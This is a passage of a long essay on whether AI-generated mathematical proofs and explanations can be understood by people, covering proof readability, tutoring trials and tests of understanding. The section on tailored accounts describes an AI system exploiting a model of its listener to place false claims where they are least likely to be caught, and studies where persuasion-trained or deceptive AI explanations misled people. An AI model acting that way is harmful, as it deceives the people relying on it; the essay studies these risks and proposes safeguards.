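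The 0.68 figure comes from comparing Opus with itself, so it partly measures one model's habits. Li and colleagues report that different models also generally overlapped more with one another than with Euclid, which is better evidence of a shared style.

When Li and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra to prefer established propositions, the style of its proofs barely changed. Models also took a different route from the human proof more often when the proposition was harder. For Opus, this rose from 10% of propositions where the human proof was shortest to 69% where it was longest. Euclid's geometry is very different from modern number theory, but if the same holds in research mathematics, the proofs that people most need help with will be the least familiar in structure.

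The experiment did not test readers. Li and colleagues expect proofs that repeatedly cite distant results to be harder to follow, but this probably depends on the reader. A beginner who has forgotten the three propositions that Euclid cites may prefer the proof that starts from the definition, while the expertise reversal effect suggests that the extra steps would hinder a specialist.

### Too much detail in the wrong places

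The writing is also a problem. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay based on a lecture to the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) finds that AI-written proofs have almost flawless spelling and grammar but often dwell on trivial steps and pass quickly over the most original ones, or even obscure them. They also often lack an overview that would help readers decide whether the argument is worth their time.

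Referees made the same complaint in First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research problems with unpublished solutions. Boldt suggests that models explain routine steps at length because these appear often in their training data, while a new idea does not appear there at all. A model with this habit might explain the epilepsy result with a page on how the liver processes medicines and only half a sentence on the second enzyme.

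Tao argues that a proof can be written so smoothly that it is easy to read but hard to learn from. When human authors struggle with a step, they usually leave traces, such as an apology, a change of notation or an unusually careful lemma (a smaller result used along the way). Readers can use this "natural friction", as Tao calls it, to see where to slow down. They lose that signal when a model polishes every step equally.

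Tao's example is a 1991 paper by the mathematician Jean Bourgain, which a young Tao covered in frustrated notes. Working through papers like this taught Tao how Bourgain thought, and Tao later sought them out. But this is one very gifted reader's experience, and other students may have given up on the same pages. A writer could also keep the useful signal without the struggle by saying which step is difficult and how the obvious approach fails.

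Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that no text, however good, is enough by itself, because nobody understands something deeply by passively absorbing it from a teacher, a book or a video. In this view, people have to question the ideas, try them out and reconstruct them for themselves, which is why mathematics courses set problems.

A childhood memory in Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, shows what this can look like. At about eleven, the mathematician Timothy Gowers tried to prove the simplest case of Fermat's Last Theorem, that two positive cubes never add up to a cube. This involved writing out the cubes and taking the differences between neighbours, then the differences between those:

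- cubes: 1, 8, 27, 64, 125
- first differences: 7, 19, 37, 61
- second differences: 12, 18, 24
- third differences: 6, 6

Gowers found that repeated differences of any power eventually become constant, at 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 for cubes and 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 for fourth powers. Gowers learned this from a failed attempt to prove the theorem, and a finished proof might never have included it.

Cohn's argument applies to human teachers as much as to AI ones. It doesn't rule out learning from AI, since an AI tutor could set exercises and hold back the answers. But it gives reason to doubt that a model could make people understand the Riemann proof just by writing a clear enough paper. Cohn points out that the difficulty is older than AI. Shinichi Mochizuki published a purported proof of the abc conjecture, a problem about whole numbers, and other mathematicians have been unable to fully understand it.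 Cohn says that even if the proof is valid, it has not had the impact one would hope for.

Cohn also thinks that current models are much better at solving problems than at communicating the solutions, and that they often produce "math slop" full of unnecessary complications. Human work often goes through a similar stage, but people try to clean it up before others have to read it.

### Comprehensibility as compression

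One way to make "unnecessary complications" more precise is to measure length. Letovsky (2026) suggests in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* that a proof is easier to understand when it is short given a shared library of definitions and theorems. Using something from the library adds only a mention of it to the proof's length.

Suppose someone wants to prove that 7¹⁰⁰ ends in the digit 1. They could start from 7⁴ = 2,401 and keep multiplying by 7⁴. The next result is 7⁸ = 5,764,801, which also ends in 1. After 24 multiplications they reach 7¹⁰⁰, which has 85 digits. Every step is correct, but the reader learns only that the last digit happened to be 1 each time.

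One definition shortens the proof. Call a number "one-ended" if it has the form 10a + 1, where a is a whole number.

1. The product of two one-ended numbers is one-ended, because (10a + 1)(10b + 1) = 10(10ab + a + b) + 1.
2. 7⁴ = 2,401 is one-ended.
3. 7¹⁰⁰ is 25 copies of 7⁴ multiplied together, so it is one-ended.

The new proof is shorter because all 24 multiplications followed the same pattern, and step 1 deals with that pattern once. It also shows why the result holds, so a reader can apply the same reasoning elsewhere. For example, 3⁴ = 81 ends in 1, so 3¹⁰⁰ = (3⁴)²⁵ must too. Step 1 can now go into the library and be cited in later proofs.

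The length of the proof therefore depends on what the reader already knows. Someone who has studied modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of remainders, knows a more general version of step 1 and only needs to be told that 7⁴ ends in 1.

Letovsky notes that an AI system can make a proof longer and harder to understand by failing to introduce definitions like this. *Compression is all you need* (2026), by Aksenov and colleagues, extends the idea to mathematics as a whole. In Letovsky's summary, interesting theorems are extremely rare among all possible theorems, and they differ from the others in how much they help to compress the rest.

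But length can't be the only thing that makes a proof hard to read. Gamburd recounts mathematician Akshay Venkatesh's example of a computer proof that a single axiom is enough to define a group, one of the basic structures of algebra. The proof is only thirty lines long, yet readers can't follow any two consecutive lines. Similarly, in the Euclid experiment, GPT-6 Astra departed furthest from Euclid's routes but wrote only about a fifth more words.

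A good definition also has to be one the reader can learn. A model might shorten a proof by inventing fifty new concepts, each useful in several places, but a reader would have to learn all fifty before starting.

In the 1980s, Letovsky wrote a program that searched software for familiar patterns and replaced each one with its name. A similar system could automatically turn a checkable Lean proof into an explanatory one by searching through equivalent versions for one that uses ideas people already know. Unlike Explorable Proofs, which needs a written proof, this system could start from the Lean code alone. Lean could also check every rewritten version, so rewriting could not introduce errors into the formal argument. Lean would not catch mistakes in an accompanying English explanation, though. Searching 17 million lines would also be far harder than searching an ordinary program.

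Formal libraries already contain some of the material needed to make proofs readable. Boldt describes how people turn raw Lean proofs into reusable additions to Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which models hardly ever did at the time. *An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility* (Farmer, 2026) argues that formal tools like Lean still put certification before communication, and estimates that at most 1% of people who use mathematics in their work use them. Farmer proposes keeping the precise formal language but letting authors write ordinary proofs in it, without formalising every detail. This gives up some certainty to make the mathematics easier to read and write. It might suit textbooks well, but would be riskier for a long machine-made proof that nobody has checked by hand.

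### From a first proof to a textbook

Clearer write-ups would solve only part of the problem. Tao divides the process by which a solution becomes part of mathematics into five stages:

1. Someone, or some system, finds a proof.
2. People or computers verify it.
3. Someone explains it clearly enough for other mathematicians to follow.
4. The mathematical community digests and accepts it, with the help of editors and referees.
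5. The result becomes part of the standard theory and its textbooks, often in a more general form and with a better proof than the first one.

AI has greatly sped up the first two stages, so unfinished work piles up at the later ones. Tao calls this "proof indigestion". Suppose a field receives 50 verified proofs a month and can digest five. Proving theorems faster would only lengthen the queue, but doubling the number of people digesting proofs would double what the field learns.

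In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) say they think the queue does harm. In 1979, with Alan Perlis, they had argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing its proof. This process depends on scarce human attention, and they describe OpenAI's October release as "industrial pollution" because readers must use that attention to search for the worthwhile papers. Their concern is strongest for results that are hard to tell apart without reading them. A proof about the zeros of the zeta function attracts readers anyway, and Leech and colleagues report that others have already built on it.

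In September, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that it would work with an independent group on reviewing and communicating its results. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, released with the October papers, it promised better citations and exposition in future releases, and money for workshops on understanding major AI results.

Three more discoveries followed on 26 October. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". Before releasing them, the company asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to understand the results. The experts recommended a different release strategy for each discovery. This approach puts someone in charge of stages 3 and 4, whereas no one was in charge of them when hundreds of papers were posted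 at once. But people outside the company still have to do the work, and covering 372 problems would require a great many shepherds.

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation committed $15 million in money and resources to support mathematicians who evaluate AI-produced research. Divided evenly among the 719 manuscripts that OpenAI then listed, this would be about $21,000 each.

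*On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport* (2026), a physics paper, recommends isolating manageable pieces of a long argument and rederiving each by more familiar methods, perhaps with help from AI, in the hope that this will lead some readers to simpler proofs.

Tao proposes that authors should publish a result only if they can show that they understand it by giving a clear, expert-level talk. In Tao's view, a proof that nobody can properly explain is incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. Live questions would be a stronger test than a talk alone, because authors could rehearse a talk from a script that a model wrote.

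These measures require mathematicians to do work that their profession has rarely rewarded. Zibrowius (2026) argues in *Disgusted by AI?* that mathematicians have always given most credit to whoever first proved a theorem, and much less to whoever found a nicer proof or explained it beautifully. Zibrowius rejects the idea that AI companies have corrupted a culture devoted to shared understanding. Tao and Cohn also think that digesting proofs earns too little credit. If they are right, a young mathematician who spends two years making the Navier–Stokes proof readable is taking a career risk, however useful the result.

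### Can models do the rewriting?

Boldt wants people to write the explanations, because human experts still have a better overview of their fields and can say why a result matters. People wrote the explanations of the Jacobian counterexample with help from language models, which suggests a middle course. But that counterexample was short, so they didn't have to find the main idea in thousands of pages.

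Someone who understands a machine-assisted proof can still explain its outline quickly. Before OpenAI's announcement, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem with machine assistance. Gamburd reports that Buckmaster explained the main ideas to Tao in a half-hour phone call. Buckmaster had worked on the problem for a year and Tao is an expert on these equations, so they could skip nearly all the prerequisites.

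To do Buckmaster's part, a model would need to identify the few ideas that matter and judge what the listener already knows. Tao expects models to get considerably better at exposition, but calls it a "fuzzier" goal than verification. Lean can immediately check whether a model's proof works, but no comparable check exists for whether a paragraph makes the idea clear. A model trained to please its readers may also learn the over-polished style that Tao warns about.

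### Whether an unread proof is enough

De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, argue that a genuine proof has to be both logical and intelligible. It is logical if a machine can check it, and intelligible if it gives people ideas they can grasp, pass on and use to make further progress. For most of history, logical proofs were also intelligible, because nobody could construct a very long one without first understanding why the theorem was true.

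They therefore regard OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result as an answer but doubt that it is a solution yet. They note that the Clay Mathematics Institute asks for a proof because a proof gives "not only certitude, but also understanding". They also think understanding without certitude is not enough. An inspiring argument with gaps can hold a field back, since others can neither rely on the result nor get credit for completing it.

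De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, add that an intelligible proof lets people believe a theorem without trusting anyone else, since in principle they can go back and check it themselves. Mathematicians already accept many results they have never checked. Gamburd compares this to holding a promissory note, because anyone with the right training could follow the argument if they wanted to. A proof that nobody could ever follow would have to be taken on faith. By this standard, the 166-page Navier–Stokes text is still a promissory note, as people can presumably read it. (Whether some theorems have no proof short enough for anyone to follow is a separate question.)

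Part of this disagreement is about the word "proof". Lean's certificate establishes that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and mathematicians can safely use the many results that depend on it. De Toffoli and Duede's argument is more persuasive as a claim about what mathematicians want than about what has been proved. Their view of what mathematicians want has wide support. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration, published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), that describes solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

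AI-written proofs may become easier to read, because models may learn to find more natural proofs as well as to write better. Gamburd quotes a test proposed in August by Gowers, a Fields medallist who did not sign the declaration. Machines would pass it by proving theorems with methods that are new and surprising but "with hindsight come to seem beautiful and natural". If models start to find such proofs, explaining them should be much easier.

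The newer models in the Euclid experiment made fewer errors than Opus, but they relied on foundations at least as much, and instructions did little to change that. Write-ups may well improve, but that would help with only the third of Tao's five stages. People would still have to read the proofs, work with the ideas and decide which of them belong in textbooks.

Alpöge expects the Riemann proof to become massively simpler, perhaps very soon. According to Torres's summary, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson also expects the proof to stand, but thinks it will take years to distil the ideas from its 17 million lines.

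## How can we tell whether a listener has understood?

People often think they understand something until they have to explain it themselves, so asking listeners whether they understood a proof or other result is the easiest check but not a reliable one.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil gave this illusion its name in 2002, after experiments that began with 16 students at Yale. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure:

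1. Participants learned to rate their understanding on a seven-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

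People claimed less understanding after writing the explanations than before. They had overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as capital cities), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta). General overconfidence would have affected all of these equally. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that the difference may arise because people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts work together.

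Part of the effect may come from how people interpret the question, because Silk-Eglit and Kurtz found that first ratings were more accurate when people were told to think about how a thing physically works instead of what it is for. Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, discusses another possible cause, regression to the mean, in which extreme ratings tend to be followed by more moderate ones. But regression should raise low ratings as well as lower high ones, so it can't easily explain why the average rating fell.

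Messeri and Crockett (2024) argue in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* that AI tools can give scientists the same illusion. Their evidence comes from earlier experiments in which people mistook other people's knowledge for their own. For example, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon reported understanding it better themselves, although nobody had explained it to them. Other studies found that people overestimated their knowledge after searching the internet or answering test questions with AI. A mathematician who hears that Lean has accepted a proof might make a similar mistake.

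Messeri and Crockett also point out that people prefer simple, broad and quantitative explanations, which can feel enlightening without being so. They imagine a scientist who believes they understand a phenomenon because their AI model predicts it with 97% accuracy. Even a very accurate model may have little to do with the process that produced the data, so a more accurate model would not remove the illusion of understanding. It might even strengthen the illusion, because the scientist would have fewer failed predictions to wonder about.

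Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, asks whether scientists are always under an illusion of understanding, since their explanations are always incomplete. Heck answers that they can treat every explanation as provisional and expose its gaps with tests it might fail. The same approach works for a listener, whose understanding is easier to judge from what they can do than from whether they feel they understand.

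### Six measures and one doctor

Suppose the family doctor in the epilepsy example spends an hour learning about the two enzymes from an AI tutor. Six measures of the doctor's understanding might give these results:

| Measure | What the doctor does | Passed? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | Rates their understanding as 6 out of 7 | Yes |
| Recall | Names both enzymes and the drug that blocks the second | Yes |
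| Predicting the system's next answer | Says correctly which of ten new patients the system would take off drug B | Yes |
| Explaining back | Repeats the tutor's account almost word for word | Yes |
| Solving a new problem unaided | Gives a carrier on drug A an antifungal medicine whose label says it blocks the second enzyme | No |
| Retention after a month | Remembers to keep carriers off drug B, but not why | Partly |

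The doctor has learned a rule about two drugs and can recite the reason for it, but doesn't use that reason when the second drug changes. If a trial stopped at the fourth row, the lesson would look like a complete success.

Explaining back is a better test if the questioner asks something the tutor never said, such as why the two drugs are safe together for most people. But a listener who has learned a lot can still fail it. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas found some of its moves in new positions, but it is unclear whether they could have explained those moves.

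Researchers in explainable AI often test whether people can predict what a system will do. Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal found in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) that people's ratings of explanations did not show which ones helped them make such predictions. Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). If a model explains that eagles can fly because all birds can, a listener will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it then answers that they can't, its explanation has misled the listener. GPT-4's explanations often failed this kind of test, and the ones people found plausible were no more reliable.

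However, predicting a system's output is different from understanding its result. If the system gave bad advice about some group of patients, a doctor who predicted it perfectly would expect that advice and might never notice the problem.

A new problem is the hardest of these tests to pass without understanding, but one problem isn't enough. A doctor guessing at yes-or-no questions would get one right half the time, but five in a row only about 3% of the time. The problems must also depend on the idea being taught, not on other knowledge. If the label hadn't said that the antifungal blocks the second enzyme, we couldn't have told whether the doctor had misunderstood the lesson or just didn't know that fact.

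A delayed test is useful because people can do well straight after a lesson by relying on wording they will soon forget. But someone can understand a proof in March and be unable to reconstruct it in June. Seeing how quickly they relearn it would help to distinguish forgetting from never having understood.

### When help makes people worse

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested how well students work without AI after practising with it. The trial took place in autumn 2023 at a large high school in Turkey, with nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, students practised on set problems, and then they took an exam with books and laptops closed. The researchers assigned each class to practise with only textbooks and notes, with an ordinary GPT-4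 chat program, or with a tutor based on GPT-4. They gave the tutor the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and told it to give hints instead of answers.

| | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes (average) | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Ordinary chat, compared with textbooks | +48% | −17% |
| Tutor that gave hints, compared with textbooks | +127% | No significant difference |

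Students who used the ordinary chat didn't realise they had learned less, and those who used the hint-giving tutor thought they had done better in the exam when they hadn't. A survey alone would therefore have missed the harm from the chat and suggested a benefit from the tutor that didn't exist.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar effect in adults after about 15 minutes. People solved fraction problems either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar, which disappeared without warning before the last three problems. In the larger of two experiments, which analysed 585 people, those who had been given AI solved 71% of these problems, compared with 77% for those who had worked alone. The gap was wider in the smaller experiment, at 57% against 74%, but the way it excluded people who couldn't do fractions may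 have exaggerated the difference. People who had lost the AI also skipped more problems, though the difference was significant only in the smaller experiment.

### When AI teaches well

Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues had much better results with a tutor they built for a Harvard physics course. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025) compares it with "active learning" classes, in which students work on problems together with help from experienced instructors. Over two weeks, each of the 194 students learned one topic from the tutor and another in class, so the researchers could compare the same people under both conditions. According to a summary of the preprint, *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, students learned more than twice as much from the tutor, in less time. The comparison was strong because the classes were already good, but it covered only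 two lessons. Harvard's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) reports that the researchers recommend such a tutor mainly for introducing difficult material, which would free class time for advanced problems.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial that Google's LearnLM team and the learning platform Eedi ran with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. When a student got a mathematics question wrong, the platform gave a written hint or opened a chat with either a human tutor or LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. A human tutor checked every message from LearnLM before the student saw it, and approved about three-quarters of them with tiny changes or none. The most common reason for larger edits was that LearnLM kept asking questions after students had lost patience.

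The trial had three measures of success, which give quite different impressions of how much tutoring helped:

| Share of students who succeeded | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the same question correctly on a second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got any question right after the help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Answered the first question on the next topic correctly | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

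On a second try at the same question, students tutored by a human did almost 26 percentage points better than students given a hint, but on the next topic they did only 4.5 points better. A student who has just talked through a question can often answer it without having learned anything that applies elsewhere. Students tutored by LearnLM did 5.5 points better on the next topic than those tutored by humans, but the plausible range ran from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The trial didn't test LearnLM without supervision.

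### The larger trials of 2026

In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) tested AI models as tutors, without supervision and with very little added software. The 2,383 participants took a 27-question practice paper for the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a test for admission to American graduate schools. They then spent an hour with a human tutor on a video call, with one of 13 AI tutors by text, or watching unrelated videos. Afterwards they took a second paper, which neither kind of tutor had seen. Scores rose by 6.15 percentage points more after AI tutoring than after the videos, or between one and two extra correct answers.

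On average, AI tutoring raised scores by 0.58 points less than human tutoring, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.18 points less to 1.03 points more. Northcutt and colleagues had decided to call the two equivalent if this whole interval lay within 4.09 points of zero, which it did. The result is still compatible with human tutoring being about a third more effective. The researchers could not establish equivalence for the verbal paper on its own. The comparison with unrelated videos shows that an hour of tutoring is better than no study, but not that it is better than an hour with a textbook.

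A trial with British students revising for GCSE science exams, usually taken at 16, made that comparison. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), students offered an AI platform called Medly averaged 13.95 marks on the final test, about a third of a standard deviation higher than the 11.39 averaged by students who revised as usual. But only 644 of the 929 students who began the trial took the final test, and the dropout rate was higher in the comparison group (33.2%) than in the Medly group (27.7%), which may have biased the result.

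The largest trial let teachers decide how to use AI. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) followed 7,200 students in 55 classes on subjects such as statistics and data analysis. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start using their instructor's AI design at once or to wait a term. They compared how far exam results had changed since earlier years, using only exams taken without AI. Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59), enough to move an average student to about the 63rd percentile.

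Students' satisfaction and engagement did not detectably change, so course evaluations would not have revealed the benefit, much as students in Turkey did not notice the harm. The instructors built 33 kinds of tool, including simulated clients to interview and tutors that asked questions before giving answers. The trial was too small to show which tools worked.

### Who does the work

The most likely reason these trials had different results is that students did the thinking in some and the AI did it in others. In the Turkish trial, students' most common message to the ordinary chat was "What is the answer?" In the larger fractions experiment, AI users who said they mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems on their own, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. The two groups started with similar scores, but people chose how to use the AI, so motivation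 could explain part of the gap. Most instructors in the university trial made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before the AI gave an answer.

Another weakness of the ordinary chat in Turkey was that it answered only 51% of the practice problems correctly, so Bastani and colleagues checked whether students did worse in the exam on problems like the ones it got wrong. Its logical errors, by far the most common kind, made no significant difference to their exam results. Students may have learned little from its correct answers either, if they merely copied them. This fits Cohn's view that nobody understands mathematics deeply by passively absorbing it.

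A newer or more capable model may not change this by itself. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pooled earlier studies, found that the effect did not differ significantly by discipline, course length, platform or model version. In the fractions experiments, GPT-5 could give the right answer every time because it had the solutions, but people still did worse afterwards.

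The trials' effects are also hard to compare, because the students in Turkey were reviewing a topic a teacher had just explained, while the Harvard students were learning a new one. All of them studied established material, so teachers could tell the better tutors which mistakes to expect, but nobody could yet do that for a new theorem.

### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

Some listeners need to decide whether to accept a result as well as learn from it. Accepting a system's wrong answers is called over-reliance. An explanation can reduce it by exposing a bad reason, or increase it by making a wrong answer sound well founded.

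In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. People with the system's advice did better than either people or the system alone. Adding explanations did not improve their results, but it made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

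Overall accuracy can hide this effect. Suppose a system is right about 80% of yes-or-no questions, and people reject its advice when they disagree:

| | Accept correct advice | Accept wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 80% | 50% | 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 74% |
| With explanations | 95% | 80% | 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 80% |

With the explanations, people's accuracy rises by six points, but they catch only a fifth of the system's mistakes instead of half. They would have been just as accurate if they had accepted all of the system's output.

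Explanations help when they make an answer easier to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues showed this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), with five studies of 731 people in total. In their main task, an AI system suggested which exit a maze led to. On difficult mazes, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the explanation made errors quick to spot, for example by marking a route that visibly ran through a wall. Explanations that took as much effort to check as solving the maze didn't help. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that many earlier experiments had disappointing results because most of their explanations gave people no way to verify the answer.

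By this standard, the story about the patient's weak switch is a poor explanation, because a patient can't look inside their own liver. Telling the doctor which blood level to measure would be much better. Likewise, a proof is a much better explanation if it specifies exactly which earlier theorem it uses and where.

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models* (2025), Valdemar Danry and colleagues asked 589 people to judge news headlines after an AI system had labelled them true or false, sometimes incorrectly. They report that a wrong label shifted people's beliefs more when it came with a deceptive explanation. Explanations with obvious logical flaws were less persuasive, so people were paying some attention to the reasoning. They had more trouble with valid reasoning from false premises.

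### An account fitted to the listener

Tailoring adds a further risk, because a model of the listener that helps a system teach can also help it persuade. If the model indicates that the doctor is confident about drug interactions but shaky on genetics, the system can spend more time on genetics. It could also make a false claim about genetics, where the doctor is least likely to notice. This can happen even if nobody designed the system to deceive, because training on people's preferences can reward whatever listeners find convincing.

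Experiments on political persuasion give the best evidence of how much personal information adds, but their results conflict. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate a topic online with another person or with GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, sex, education, politics and a few similar facts. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that a participant would move towards its side were 81% higher than with a human opponent. Without it, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than a person.

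Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts found no such advantage when they showed 8,587 people single messages written by GPT-4. The messages changed people's minds, but those tailored to the reader's characteristics were not significantly more persuasive than the others. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in Britain talk with 19 models. Personalisation had only a small effect. Training and instructing the models to persuade had a larger one, mainly because the models then made more factual claims. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

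These studies suggest that fluent, dense arguments are currently more dangerous than tailored ones. But the personal information they used for tailoring was mostly demographic. They didn't test a tutor that has spent an hour finding out what someone knows, doubts and misunderstands, which would have far better information for tailoring its arguments.

Tailoring can also bring people closer to the truth. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had GPT-4 Turbo talk with more than 2,000 people who believed a conspiracy theory. The model responded to the specific evidence each person gave for their belief. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) reports that belief fell by about a fifth on average and was still lower two months later. Good tutors use the same technique to correct misconceptions, but it would probably also work to convince people of something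 false.

Tailoring also prevents listeners from checking the same text for one another. Suppose an explanation makes 20 claims, three of them false, and each reader properly checks four at random. One reader has a 51% chance of finding at least one false claim. If five people independently check the same explanation, the chance that at least one of them finds a false claim is 97%. If each person gets a different explanation, the others' checks don't help, and each has only a 51% chance of finding a false claim in their own. A system could keep most of this protection by giving everyone the same central claims and varying only the order, examples and background.

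### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to make listeners do something before they or anyone else decides that they have understood. Asking them to explain one point can also change how well they think they understand others. Wilson found that when people had to explain some devices, they also lowered their ratings of their understanding of devices they hadn't explained. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining one phenomenon can expose an illusion of understanding about an unrelated one. But one round of explaining may not remove the illusion completely. In Wilson's second experiment, at least part of it remained a week later, even for devices that people had already tried to explain.

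Questions can also interrupt a listener who is about to accept a wrong answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), for example by having them make their own decision before seeing the system's advice. Such designs reduced over-reliance on the system more than explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the ones that reduced it most. A company that tunes its product to please users would probably remove those designs.

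The explainer should not write the questions that test the listener. A tutor that sets its own test can teach the answers to it, knowingly or not, so Northcutt and colleagues did not show their tutors the final test. For a new result, a specialist or a separate system could write problems from the result itself without seeing the explanation.

A second explainer can help in the same way if it works from the result rather than from the first explanation. If drug B weakens drug A a little in everybody according to one explanation, but only carriers are at risk according to the other, the listener at least knows to ask who is affected. But two models trained on similar material may make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

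Hearing both sides from one model is less useful. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Chenglei Si and colleagues (2023) asked people to check factual claims. People worked faster with a model's explanation than with search results and were about as accurate overall, but they trusted the explanation too much when it was wrong. Showing them the model's arguments for and against each claim reduced this overtrust, but did not make them significantly more accurate than search results did.

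Listeners also need access to the full result, including the data, the proof and whatever the explanation left out. Few will read it all and many will never open it, but a listener who doubts a sentence can look up the passage it came from, and a specialist can check the claims that the doctor or the patient can't. Each claim in the explanation therefore has to point to a particular line of the proof or table of the data, because a link to a 166-page text wouldn't help most readers check it.

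## Are there results that cannot be explained to a given listener, or to any human?

When a listener fails a fair test of understanding, the explanation may have been poor, or it may be that no explanation could have worked. Four obstacles could be responsible, from the mildest to the most severe:

1. The listener lacks prerequisites and needs time to learn them.
2. The explanation is too long for one person to work through.
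3. No short explanation exists.
4. The result depends on concepts that no human mind can form.

Missing prerequisites are an everyday problem, but nobody has yet confirmed an example of a concept beyond human minds.

### Missing prerequisites

Suppose a result depends on 40 concepts that a listener seems to lack, and each takes five hours to learn. Learning them all would take 200 hours, which is five weeks of full-time study or nearly four years at an hour a week. Questions based on a prerequisite graph might show that the listener already knows 15 of the concepts, leaving 125 hours. Extra teachers wouldn't shorten that time much, because the listener still has to learn every remaining concept.

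A listener with ten minutes has only 1/1,200 of the 200 hours. In that time, an explainer can honestly cover what the result is, how people know it is correct, what follows from it, and what the listener would have to learn to understand why it is true.

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Charlesworth (2014) points out in *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* that a program of under two dozen lines could search for an exception, yet mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove that the search would never succeed. A listener can learn in ten minutes what the program looks for, but not why it will never find it, and the explainer should tell them that.

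A short explanation should also give the listener something to build on. Yampolskiy lists answers that young children get when they ask where babies come from. "A seed from the daddy and an egg from the mommy" is crude, but biology lessons can refine it later. A child who is told that a stork brings babies will have to unlearn it.

Even people who have the time may not want to spend it this way. In the interview *David Deutsch*, the physicist gave the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel the example of someone who often talks of wanting to speak Mandarin and could learn it, but will never want it enough to do the work.

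### Length

The 60,000 pages of the Riemann proof would take one person 6,000 hours to read, or about three working years, even at ten pages an hour, which is fast for research mathematics. Sixty people could read 1,000 pages each in 100 hours, but each would then know only a sixtieth of the proof.

It is less clear whether the sixty would understand the proof as a group. They could use the theorem and explain why it holds, if each question reached the right person. Applying the proof's idea to a new problem would be harder, because someone would have to notice that the problem resembles a part of the proof they may never have read.

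Dividing the proof so that each part establishes one short statement would help. A coordinator could then read the sixty statements and the argument that connects them, and take the rest on trust. One person can understand the main idea if it is visible at that level, but if it is spread over thousands of small steps, the coordinator learns only that the parts fit together.

Mathematicians already rely on this kind of division. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, has a proof of more than 10,000 pages by about 100 authors.

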